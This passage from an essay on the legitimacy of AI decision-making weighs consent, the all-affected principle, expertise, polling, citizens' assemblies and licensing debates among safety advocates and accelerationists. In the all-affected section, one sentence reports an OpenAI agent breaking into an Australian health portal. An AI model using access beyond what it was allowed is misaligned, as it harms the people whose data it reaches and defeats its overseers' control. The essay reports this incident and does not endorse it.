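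These officials are likely to find an investor's arguments familiar and convincing, and they know whom to call for advice. No union leader or civil rights lawyer has a comparable advantage in this administration. These connections are weaker evidence of influence over particular decisions. Kupor's ordinary job is federal hiring, which has little to do with whether states may regulate chatbots, and his place on the task force is too new to have had any visible effect. Having friends in the White House also did not save the moratorium in the Senate.

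The safety camp has mostly worked at the staff level. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Members of Congress have small staffs and few people who understand machine learning, so a free expert is hard to refuse. Whoever drafts a senator's briefing for a hearing has some say in which questions the senator asks, and a fellow whose salary comes from an AI safety funder may well think first of catastrophic risks.

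Outside groups were paying for congressional staff before the safety camp did. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for its AI fellows in the Senate. A legislator could get free advice on AI that autumn from a foundation worried about extinction or from a programme that AI companies supported. A group representing people who had lost benefits because of an algorithm would have struggled to make the same offer. This is the critics' best evidence on access, because both routes supplied the expertise and neither depended on persuading voters.

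Safety advocates also held more senior posts under President Biden, such as Paul Christiano's at the government's AI standards centre. Since January 2025, senior appointments have favoured advocates of acceleration. Access therefore depends a good deal on who wins the presidency, which weakens the claim that a small circle controls both agendas. But a change of president doesn't give access to people whom neither camp hires.

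### Votes that the companies lost

Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the 2026 midterms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta need more computing power, and five weeks earlier Trump had stood with their leaders and promised rapid construction. If the companies controlled the agenda, they would have kept the question off the ballot or won more than one of the votes.

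The figure overstates how unpopular data centres are, because opponents have most reason to force a vote where they expect to win. Local measures also can't stop a company from building in the next county. The result is evidence against the power of the companies more than against that of the two camps together, since many safety advocates would welcome fewer data centres. Still, in these decisions the industry was united, outsiders wanted the opposite, and the outsiders won nearly every time.

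Parents have had more mixed results. In October 2025 Newsom signed a California law that requires companion chatbots to have safeguards for children and for users who talk of suicide, a cause Megan Garcia had taken up after her son's death. On the same day, after opposition from technology companies, he vetoed a stricter bill that could have barred minors from many such chatbots.

In September 2026, the month of the accord, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also brought the issue to Congress with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, which is the companies' main project, and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky has asked for something similar for years, so the safety camp can claim some of the credit.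 But Sanders has spent his career attacking the power of billionaires, and he had reason to distrust the ones in AI without any influence from LessWrong.

The bill shows that some people in power will consider not building the technology, so any critic who thinks nobody will is wrong. It is weaker evidence about whether that option has a chance, because any member of Congress can introduce a bill and party leaders let most of them die without a vote. This one will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

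## What would make decisions about AI legitimate

If Congress banned superintelligent AI, the companies might call the law foolish, but few people would deny that Congress had the right to pass it. Critics say that Altman, Amodei and their funders have no such right to make decisions of similar importance. This premise about legitimacy is a moral claim, so counting ties or votes cannot settle it.

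### Where a right to decide might come from

Legitimacy here means a right to make decisions for other people, who then have some duty to accept the result even if they dislike it. Someone can decide well without having that right, as a thief does by giving stolen money to a hospital. Legitimacy is also different from popularity. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), which concerns software that makes decisions about people, argues that theorists often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with other virtues such as accuracy, expertise and efficiency.

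The most obvious source of legitimacy is consent. Companies that pay for Claude agree to Anthropic's terms, but a patient whose records a criminal steals with Claude's help never did. Some philosophers have argued that people consent to a government just by staying in its territory. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried onto a ship asleep doesn't accept the captain's authority by staying aboard when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. This objection applies even more strongly to AI, because people who dislike it have even less chance of getting away from it.

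Accountability means that the people who decide have to explain themselves and that others can overturn the decision or remove them, but it doesn't require anyone's agreement in advance. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public needs ways to challenge decisions collectively, to guard against mistakes, exclusion and arbitrary rule. An appeal after a catastrophe would come too late, so for the dangers that most worry safety advocates, accountability has to start before a decision takes effect.

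Good results are a poor source of legitimacy, because nobody knows them when the decision is made. If a company releases a risky model and nothing goes wrong, it may have been lucky. People also disagree about which results are good. A model that speeds up cancer research and eliminates a million office jobs would look like a success to some and a disaster to others.

The remaining candidate is expertise, which AI companies have more of than anyone else.

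The legitimacy premise, as critics usually state it, is too broad. People don't need to be elected to write an essay, ask a question or pay for someone's research. Gebru and Yudkowsky both changed the debate about AI without anyone's permission, and both had every right to. The senator who asked his guests for their p(doom) was elected, unlike his critics. People need a right to decide when they impose a rule or a serious risk on others who can't refuse it.

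Critics can reply that a foundation supplying most of a field's charitable money does more than express an opinion, because the questions it ignores may go unstudied. That complaint is fair, but having two or three more large funders would address it better than a public vote on every grant.

### Everyone a decision affects

Medieval lawyers took from Roman law the maxim that all must approve what touches all. Political theorists now call this the all-affected principle. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces the principle's appeal to the intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because otherwise they are subject to forces they can hardly control. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) attributes its appeal for many people to its simplicity.

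The best-known analysis of the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), by the political theorist Robert Goodin. Goodin supports the principle but found it circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who votes. For example, a town that votes on damming its river will affect the villages downstream only if it builds the dam. Goodin concluded that everyone whom any possible outcome might affect should have a vote, which comes close to giving everyone in the world a vote on everything.

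This conclusion nearly describes the facts about AI, though it would sound absurd for a town's parking rules. When one of OpenAI's agents broke into a health portal in Australia, it affected people who could not vote for any official with power over OpenAI. An illustrator in Manila competes with image generators made in California. If safety advocates are right about extinction, everyone alive has a stake in what a few companies do next year.

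People who aren't born yet also have a stake in decisions about AI, but they can't vote. Someone living would have to speak for them, and both the safety and acceleration camps already claim to. Longtermists point to the future people whom extinction would prevent from existing, and accelerationists point to those who would die waiting for cures. If future generations were given a seat, the two camps would therefore still disagree about how it should vote.

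The principle also seems to include too many people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer affects all of them deeply, but they don't get a vote on whom she marries. By the same reasoning, a company that drops a popular chatbot doesn't owe its lonelier users a vote. Whether people are owed a say seems to depend on whether the decision interferes with something they have a right to, such as their safety or property, and not simply on whether they care about it.

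Even a vote of the whole world could not legitimately decide everything. In a later article, *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) argues that an ideal democracy could justifiably let everybody vote, but not on everything, because some limits follow from the logic of democracy itself. For example, a majority that abolishes all future elections takes from later majorities the power it has just used. The same objection would apply to a vote to build a machine that people could never overrule.

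### Knowing better than the voters

The oldest argument against letting the public decide is Plato's. Passengers don't vote on how to steer a ship, because steering takes skill, and Plato thought governing does too. The philosopher Jason Brennan made a modern version of the argument in *Against Democracy* (2016). A defendant has a right not to have ignorant or careless jurors decide the case. Brennan argues that citizens have a similar right against ignorant voters, whose mistakes also harm other people.

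AI seems to be a good case for rule by the competent. Few voters could interpret a test of whether a model helps with building a virus, and misreading one could kill people who had no part in interpreting it. Most of the people who can interpret such tests work at frontier AI companies or at small organisations such as METR.

David Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy" for rule by those who know, accepts that some people know better than others how to govern but denies that this gives them a right to do it. His reply to them in *Democratic Authority* (2008) is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a surgeon who is certain that a patient needs an operation still may not operate if the patient refuses.

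Estlund thinks that political power needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept, and reasonable people don't agree on who the experts are, certainly not in AI. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio came to fear that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun dismissed the idea. Putting experts in charge would therefore require someone to choose among them, and whoever made that choice would hold the real power.

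The expertise also has limits. An engineer may be able to estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker, but can't use that skill to determine how much of this risk a society should accept in return for faster drug discovery. When Altman said that the world should accept some bad things for the sake of AI's benefits, he was making a judgment about acceptable risk, on which he has no more authority than anyone else.

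But Estlund does think knowledge matters. If fairness were all that mattered, he points out, a society could decide everything by flipping a coin, which treats everyone alike. He defends democracy partly because it tends to do better than chance. His argument therefore allows voters to hand technical decisions to experts, so long as the voters can take those decisions back.

### A model its own maker thinks is risky

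Suppose a company has finished a model that excels at finding software flaws. Its staff think there is a 1 percent chance that criminals will use the model for an attack that costs each of a billion people $1,000. But the model would save each of the company's ten million customers $2,000. Who has the right to decide whether to release it?

If each of these people gets one vote and votes in their own interest, the bystanders win by 100 to 1, because each bystander faces an expected loss of $10 and gains nothing.

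Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a different rule, which weights each person's vote in proportion to how much the decision affects them compared with everyone else. The customers have $20 billion at stake in total and the bystanders have $10 billion, so the customers would win by 2 to 1. Another proposal, which Angell and Huseby attribute to Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to spread over many decisions as they like. Most bystanders would probably save theirs for decisions that could cost them more than $10.

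The all-affected principle doesn't determine which rule is right. The outcome under the proportional rule also depends heavily on the 1 percent estimate. If the true figure is 3 percent, the bystanders' stake rises to $30 billion and they win. The estimate comes from the company's staff, and the company earns money if the estimate is low. A vote therefore can't replace expertise here, and the experts need to be independent of the company.

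Under Estlund's reply, knowing the model better than anyone would not give the chief executive the right to expose a billion strangers to the risk. A safety board inside the company would also lack that right, even if it were more careful. The company needs permission to impose the risk, but the executive or the board may refuse to release the model on their own authority, because nobody has a duty to sell a product they consider dangerous.

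A national regulator is more legitimate. Since 1962 American drug companies have had to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe before selling it. Congress set the standard, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) apply it, and companies can challenge their decisions in court. Voters can't interpret the trial data, but they can replace the legislators who wrote the law. A similar arrangement for AI would use experts' knowledge without giving them the final say. Americans seem to favor this kind of oversight. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80 percent of the 1,690 adults surveyed supported giving the federal government power to block a risky system, and 89 percent wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release.

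An American regulator would still answer only to Americans, although most of the billion people at risk may live elsewhere. It might also approve the model, and a safety advocate who expects a release to kill everyone would not be reassured that the right people had authorised it. This is a drawback of caring who decides, because a legitimate government can make a terrible mistake, and the present American administration was elected and prefers fewer rules.

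### What Americans want, and whom they want in charge

American opinion clearly favours caution, though the size of the majority depends on how pollsters ask the question. The first three rows below come from Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026), and the last comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What adults had to judge | Result |
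|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64 percent said too fast |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Whether companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 55 percent chose stop or slow down |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | The same four options, but with stopping or slowing only "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77 percent chose stop or slow down |
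| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Whether companies must meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86 percent said yes |

The second and third rows differ by 22 points, although the polls took place about a week apart. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to stop and a time to start again, which probably explains much of the gap. Austin also cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll from the same autumn, in which 57 percent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction. The pause question combines two issues that many people judge separately, since someone can welcome better AI but oppose a data centre nearby.

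None of these questions was about who should decide, so the answers measure support for a policy and not for letting a particular group set it. Someone can want slower AI and believe that engineers are the best people to slow it down, or want faster AI and still object to Altman choosing the speed.

Austin uses the 86 percent figure to argue that a handful of officials have replaced the people's will with their own preferences. Policy does differ from public opinion, but Americans elected Trump, and an elected government is allowed to do unpopular things until the next election. The complaint is stronger against the heads of AI companies, because voters can't remove them.

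Some pollsters have asked who should make the decisions, and the answers are much more divided. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025. Asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The industry came first only because the 61 percent who chose elected government were split among three options.

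In a 2025 Gallup survey that let people choose more than one answer, 54 percent said the government should write the rules for AI companies, and 53 percent said the companies should write shared rules together (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 16 percent would let each company make its own. Asked who should test models before release, 72 percent chose independent experts, 48 percent the government, and 37 percent the companies.

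The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. The top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies, and AI companies came fourth. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it had reason to welcome that result, but Gallup's question about testing got a similar one. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans would give science 57 percent of the attention in policy debates and the public's values 42 percent. In a British survey that TechRound covered, however, 52 percent wanted the public involved before AI enters public services, and only 20 percent would leave the decision to technical specialists.

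*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll that put the critics' question almost directly. Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future. Few people would side with the billionaires when the question is worded that way, and the poll was for an organisation that Alex Bores had founded after his defeat in New York. The same 1,502 voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about, so people may want a say in AI but not want to spend much time exercising it.

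Many Americans want more regulation of AI but distrust the government that would do the regulating. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October 2026, in which 76 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. When asked about data centres, 71 percent had no trust at all in big technology companies to act in society's interest, and 59 percent had none in the national government. People who distrust officials can still prefer them to companies as decision-makers because they can vote officials out.

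Americans' answers also don't represent the views of everyone AI affects. Stanford HAI found that people's trust in their own government to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

### What critics would do instead

Austin argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Transparency would be the easiest to achieve, since the White House could publish its confidential framework for reviewing models tomorrow. Representation is harder because somebody has to decide which groups get seats.

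In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) makes a more practical proposal for schools and public agencies. Before signing a contract for an AI system, an agency would publish a plain account of what data the system needs, who may use it and who can switch the system off. The people affected would have time to ask questions, and the agency would then explain which of their concerns had changed the contract. That last step matters most, because without it an agency can consult people and then ignore them. But a school board can only choose among the products that companies offer, and has no say in what they build next.

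Workers in some countries already have more than a right to comment. German law gives elected works councils a say over technology that can monitor employees, and since 2021 a council that has to assess an AI system can call in an outside expert at the employer's expense. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI through a strike. Both methods give people power over how their own employer uses AI, but they don't help a freelance translator who has no employer to bargain with.

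Poorer countries have even less leverage. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular global dialogue on governing AI. These give every government a place to speak, but neither can stop a company in San Francisco from releasing a model.

Bores wants to make AI a subject of ordinary party politics. He told Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs". If he is right, the agenda is more open than critics assume when they say a small circle controls it.

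Others want citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly selected group of ordinary people hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) argues that periodic elections alone no longer ensure that governments respond to the public. Unlike poll respondents, assembly members have time to learn about the subject and have to listen to people who disagree. An assembly can also include people who would never join a forum or run for office. But voters don't choose the members and can't remove them, so Estlund's question applies to an assembly too. Its best claim to authority is that an elected body asked for its advice and remains responsible for what happens next.

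### What public consultations have changed

Anthropic ran the best-known early trial of public input in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for how a chatbot should behave. Their rules overlapped by roughly half with the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the public's rules. It showed less social bias than a comparable model trained on Anthropic's own rules and did about as well on language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

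OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and said at the start that the results wouldn't bind it. Two years later it asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to judge its models' answers, and compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some passages as a result and rejected or postponed other proposed changes.

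These exercises had some effect, unlike many public consultations. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale for judging how democratic an AI organisation's decisions are. Both companies would be near the bottom of any reasonable version of such a scale, because they chose the questions and kept the final say. They asked people how a chatbot should talk about contested subjects, but not whether to train a larger model, how fast to go, or what level of risk should stop a release.

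Taiwan's government gave participants a more consequential question in 2024, when scammers were using advertisements with AI-generated faces of trusted public figures to cheat people out of their savings. According to someone who helped run the process, writing in The Renovator, the organisers texted randomly chosen people and assembled a group that reflected the population. Small groups worked out how platforms should verify advertisers, who should be liable for losses, and what should happen to platforms that refused to comply. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. The citizens' contribution is hard to judge, because the government already wanted to act and few people defend fraud.

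Citizens' assemblies on other subjects show how much their effect depends on what governments do with the recommendations. In 2017 an assembly of 99 Irish citizens recommended legalizing abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for decades. The government put the constitutional ban to a referendum the next year, and 66 percent voted to remove it. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member citizens' assembly on climate policy "without filter". The assembly delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three within days, and his government and parliament weakened or dropped many of the others.

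## How the two camps say AI should be decided

Citizens' assemblies are mostly the critics' idea. Accelerationists and safety advocates have their own views on who should decide about AI, and each camp accuses the other of being the small, unelected circle.

### The charge turned around

Aella, a writer well known among rationalists, advertised a free month-long residency called PLZDONTKILLUS for people who wanted to make videos about the dangers of AI. Marc Andreessen replied on X with the accusation that at the centre of AI doomerism was "a Berkeley lifestyle grift" paid for with "dark money", surrounded by young people who believed the propaganda and ruined their lives. Verdon complained of "psyop factories". Clarke reprints both posts in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*. He would side with the accelerationists if he had to choose, but he thinks their casual attitude to the deaths AI may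 cause puts other people off.

Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict AI rules or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a few donors.

This is almost the same argument that Gebru and Hanna make, except that Sacks and Andreessen leave themselves out of the network. They have some evidence, since one foundation supplies most of the charitable money for AI safety and its staff are close to many of the people it funds. But the terms "grift" and "dark money" don't fit well, because many people who work in AI safety earn less than an AI company would pay them, and the foundation publishes its grants. Accelerationists' own super PACs have been less open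 about their donors.

Sacks's claim that the money created the distrust is weaker still. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans about AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, 37 percent were more concerned than excited and 18 percent the reverse. Safety groups may have added to the worry since then, but so have layoffs, fake pornography and data centres.

Sacks had made a narrower accusation a month earlier, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote about his fear of AI. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks said the company was pursuing "regulatory capture" and was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state rules that hurt start-ups. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep competitors out.

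Andreessen had explained how this might work in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) called a 7,000-word manifesto. He borrowed a story from the economist Bruce Yandle, in which Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they could then sell on Sundays without competition from shops. In Andreessen's version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and company heads who would profit from restrictions are the bootleggers. His account is more plausible than Sacks's because it can be true even if the people giving the warnings believe them.

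Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The best point in Amodei's long rebuttal concerned SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million a year in revenue, so a company that wanted to burden start-ups with paperwork would have supported a different law.

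Most of the people in this dispute had a stake in it. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at an investment firm that owns part of the company, as Fortune (2025) noted. Gizmodo similarly pointed out that Sacks, who worried about regulatory capture, was a venture capitalist with a government job.

### Users, markets and open models

Accelerationists also propose that the people who use AI should decide what becomes of it. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) described bad government policy as the greatest threat to start-ups and argued that American supremacy in technology depends on start-ups. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen argued that open-source AI should face no legal barriers, so that free models could compete with those of large companies and start-ups.

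There is a good case for this. Nobody knows what a new technology is for until people try it. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that no committee could collect it. A nurse or a translator can find out in an afternoon which uses of AI help, while a regulator has to guess. Unhappy customers can also leave a company today, without having to wait for an election as voters do. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't raise the price or take it away.

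Andreessen treats people's use of AI as a better guide to what they want than polls. In May 2026 he appeared on his firm's podcast with Erik Torenberg, who had set up the investors' Signal group Chatham House. According to a summary of the episode, *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* (2026), he blamed AI's poor polling on loaded questions and a hostile press, and pointed instead to growth and repeat use. He also cited a ranking in which AI came 29th among Americans' concerns. But people can dislike AI and still worry more about crime and energy bills, so the ranking doesn't show whether they approve of it.

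Heavy use is weaker evidence of approval than it looks, because people often use a product to avoid being left out. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, students who used TikTok wanted about $59 to give it up for four weeks while everyone else stayed on, but would have paid about $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up. Many of them were using TikTok even though they would have preferred that nobody did. An office worker who uses AI because her colleagues do, and who would lose her job if she didn't, may be in the same position, but Andreessen's figures include her as a satisfied customer.

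He has also argued that AI is "hyperdemocratizing" because some 600 million people already use it and five billion soon will. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* answers him with a comparison to George Orwell's *1984*, in which Party members have telescreens at home, though nobody would call the telescreen democratic. The comparison is apt because the number of people who use a technology doesn't show who controls it.

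Markets also do little for people who never chose the product. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveyed 18 of the firm's most notorious investments for a watchdog group. One was a platform where users could choose among thousands of models for making deepfakes, 96 percent of which targeted identifiable women, who had no choice in the matter.

The cost of training is a further problem for this view, because anyone may enter the market but few can afford to. Accelerationists often cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company that put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million in December 2024. That figure was based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at a rental price of $2 an hour, and left out staff, earlier research and failed experiments. Altman said OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the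 most expensive training runs was rising about 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027.

Open models therefore depend on rich companies willing to give their work away. Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open source was the path forward for AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. People who had downloaded Meta's models could keep them, but they had no right to the next one and no say in the change of policy.

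Start-ups depend on investors in a similar way. Nine firms raised half of the money that American venture funds took in during 2024, according to the data company PitchBook. When Andreessen Horowitz raised $15 billion in January 2026, it said this was more than 18 percent of all the venture capital raised in the United States in the previous year. A small number of investors therefore decide which start-ups get far enough to offer users a choice, though this isn't a monopoly, because a founder whom the firm turns down can try hundreds of others. Mike Masnick, who founded the blog Techdirt, doubts that Andreessen's concern for small companies was ever sincere, because Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

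In his *New York Times* article *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, accused his old colleagues' super PAC of trying to frighten politicians away from the subject of AI instead of arguing for a policy. He predicted that voters would turn against "a handful of billionaires" once they learned of the spending, according to Futurism's *Take This Job*. Accelerationists can fairly reply that a market needs laws that allow it to work, and that people whom a law would restrict may campaign against it, but they would then be accepting that legislatures decide how much to leave to the market.

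### What 134,015 people signed

Safety advocates say they want to take power away from the AI companies and that the public supports them. Their best evidence is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

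The second condition makes the Statement unusual. In a 2023 letter, the same institute had asked companies to pause for six months, and the one-sentence warning about extinction that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed that year included no role for the public. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the new Statement, said the public should have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future".

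The first people to sign the *Statement on Superintelligence* were an unusual mix, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). They included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and President Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice. A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope, two evangelical leaders, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and the musician will.i.am also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 names and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's letters page later listed 134,015 signatures, although the institute's site for the statement has given a count of 71,390, perhaps from an earlier date.

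Bannon and Rice do not live off grants in Berkeley, so the list of signatories is good evidence against Andreessen's description of the movement. It is weaker evidence that outsiders control the movement's agenda, because the institute wrote the sentence and everyone else could only choose whether to sign it.

The people who start such campaigns are a much narrower group than the people who join them. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Ten of the first twelve people listed on its *Individual Signatories* page work for AI safety organisations or for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of such organisations. The other two are the founder of a Chinese AI company and the head of a journalism centre at an anti-monopoly think tank.

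Safety groups have since tried harder to bring other people in. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced a declaration of principles backed by conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The Center for AI Safety collects signatures through Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition for a "global slowdown through international agreements". Popular video makers, whose channels have more than 300 million subscribers combined, promote the petition. One of those channels, Kurzgesagt, has taken grants from Open Philanthropy, the kind of tie Sacks complains about. Telling viewers about the grants would be a good idea.

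The institute also published a poll with the Statement, in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the 95 percent includes everyone who wanted mild rules or had no opinion. The accurate figure is 64 percent, which is still a large majority.

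The Statement does not specify how to tell whether its two conditions have been met. Scientists rarely settle questions by vote, and Hinton and LeCun have read the same research and reached opposite conclusions. Public support could mean a majority in one poll, a referendum or the consent of most of the world's governments. The signatories also read the text differently. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although its first line calls for a prohibition. This vagueness helped persuade both Bannon and Rice to sign, but it would be a serious fault in a law.

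### Licences and who would issue them

Anthony Aguirre filled in some of the detail the following year, in the week that world leaders met at the United Nations. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country to adopt four measures:

- licences that companies must obtain before they develop a system and again before they release it, by guaranteeing that it is safe and controllable
- legal liability for AI companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
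- a halt to the most dangerous lines of work, above all AI that improves itself
- exclusion from the country's market for any company that can't meet basic safety requirements

The last measure is the cleverest because it doesn't need the agreement of the countries that build the most powerful AI. A treaty does, and Trump had just told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Even a country that builds no AI can refuse to let an unsafe product in, and a group of large markets acting together would be expensive to ignore. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration that week that AI must stay under human control, but that is a much weaker step than closing their markets. Closing markets also wouldn't protect anyone from a system that escapes, because trade restrictions wouldn't stop it.

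Accelerationists mainly object that licences would entrench the leading companies. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* argues that the kind of rules Amodei favours would benefit Anthropic and other rich firms, because new companies couldn't afford to comply. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and staff. Anthropic could cover that with less than three hours' revenue, but a start-up with annual revenue of $10 million would have to close.

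This has happened elsewhere, after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated. Google, the largest supplier, gained market share relative to the others, though nobody had designed the law to help it.

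Safety advocates usually answer that only the largest projects should need a licence. If the rule covers only training runs that cost $1 billion or more, a $20 million licence adds at most 2 percent to the cost, and the largest companies pay it rather than start-ups.

But this works only for a while. Suppose that the ability to help design a virus first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train, and that the cost of matching it falls tenfold a year. Two years later, a company could build an equally dangerous model for $10 million, and the rule wouldn't cover it. To keep the rule working, the government would have to lower the threshold until it reached small firms and open models, which is what accelerationists fear. Safety advocates can't honestly promise both that licences will contain a dangerous ability permanently and that small developers will never need a licence.

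Open models raise the same difficulty, because nobody can guarantee that a model will stay controllable after strangers have downloaded and changed it. After Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude to run much of a cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator alarmed by the report, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought the aim was to get rules that would wipe out open-source models, which Meta published at the time. He was probably wrong about the motive, and the attack was real, but he was right that strict licensing would be very hard on open models.

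Altman's record complicates the theory that big companies want licences to keep rivals out. In May 2023 he became the best-known company head to ask for them, telling a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Two years later he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval before releasing a model. OpenAI was much larger by then and had more to gain from shutting out rivals, so the theory would predict that he would still want licences.

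A licensing agency would also need people who can tell whether a model is dangerous, and there are few of them. Safety organisations have spent years training such people, many of whom then join AI companies. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, asked the careers charity 80,000 Hours to stop listing jobs at OpenAI, which he thought was behaving recklessly. The charity kept listing the company's safety and security jobs because it thought careful people should fill them. That view is reasonable, but it has led a movement that wants to restrain the companies to recruit for them. An agency that hired from the same pool would be asking its staff to refuse licences to their former colleagues and possible future employers.

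Ordinary rules can fix some of this, such as making officials wait before joining a company and banning them from owning its shares. In September 2026, more than 100 experts signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for outside evaluators working inside AI companies (International Business Times, *More Than 100 AI Experts Sign a Letter*, 2026). Most outside evaluation still depends on the companies letting the evaluators in.

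### What Amodei and Altman have said and done

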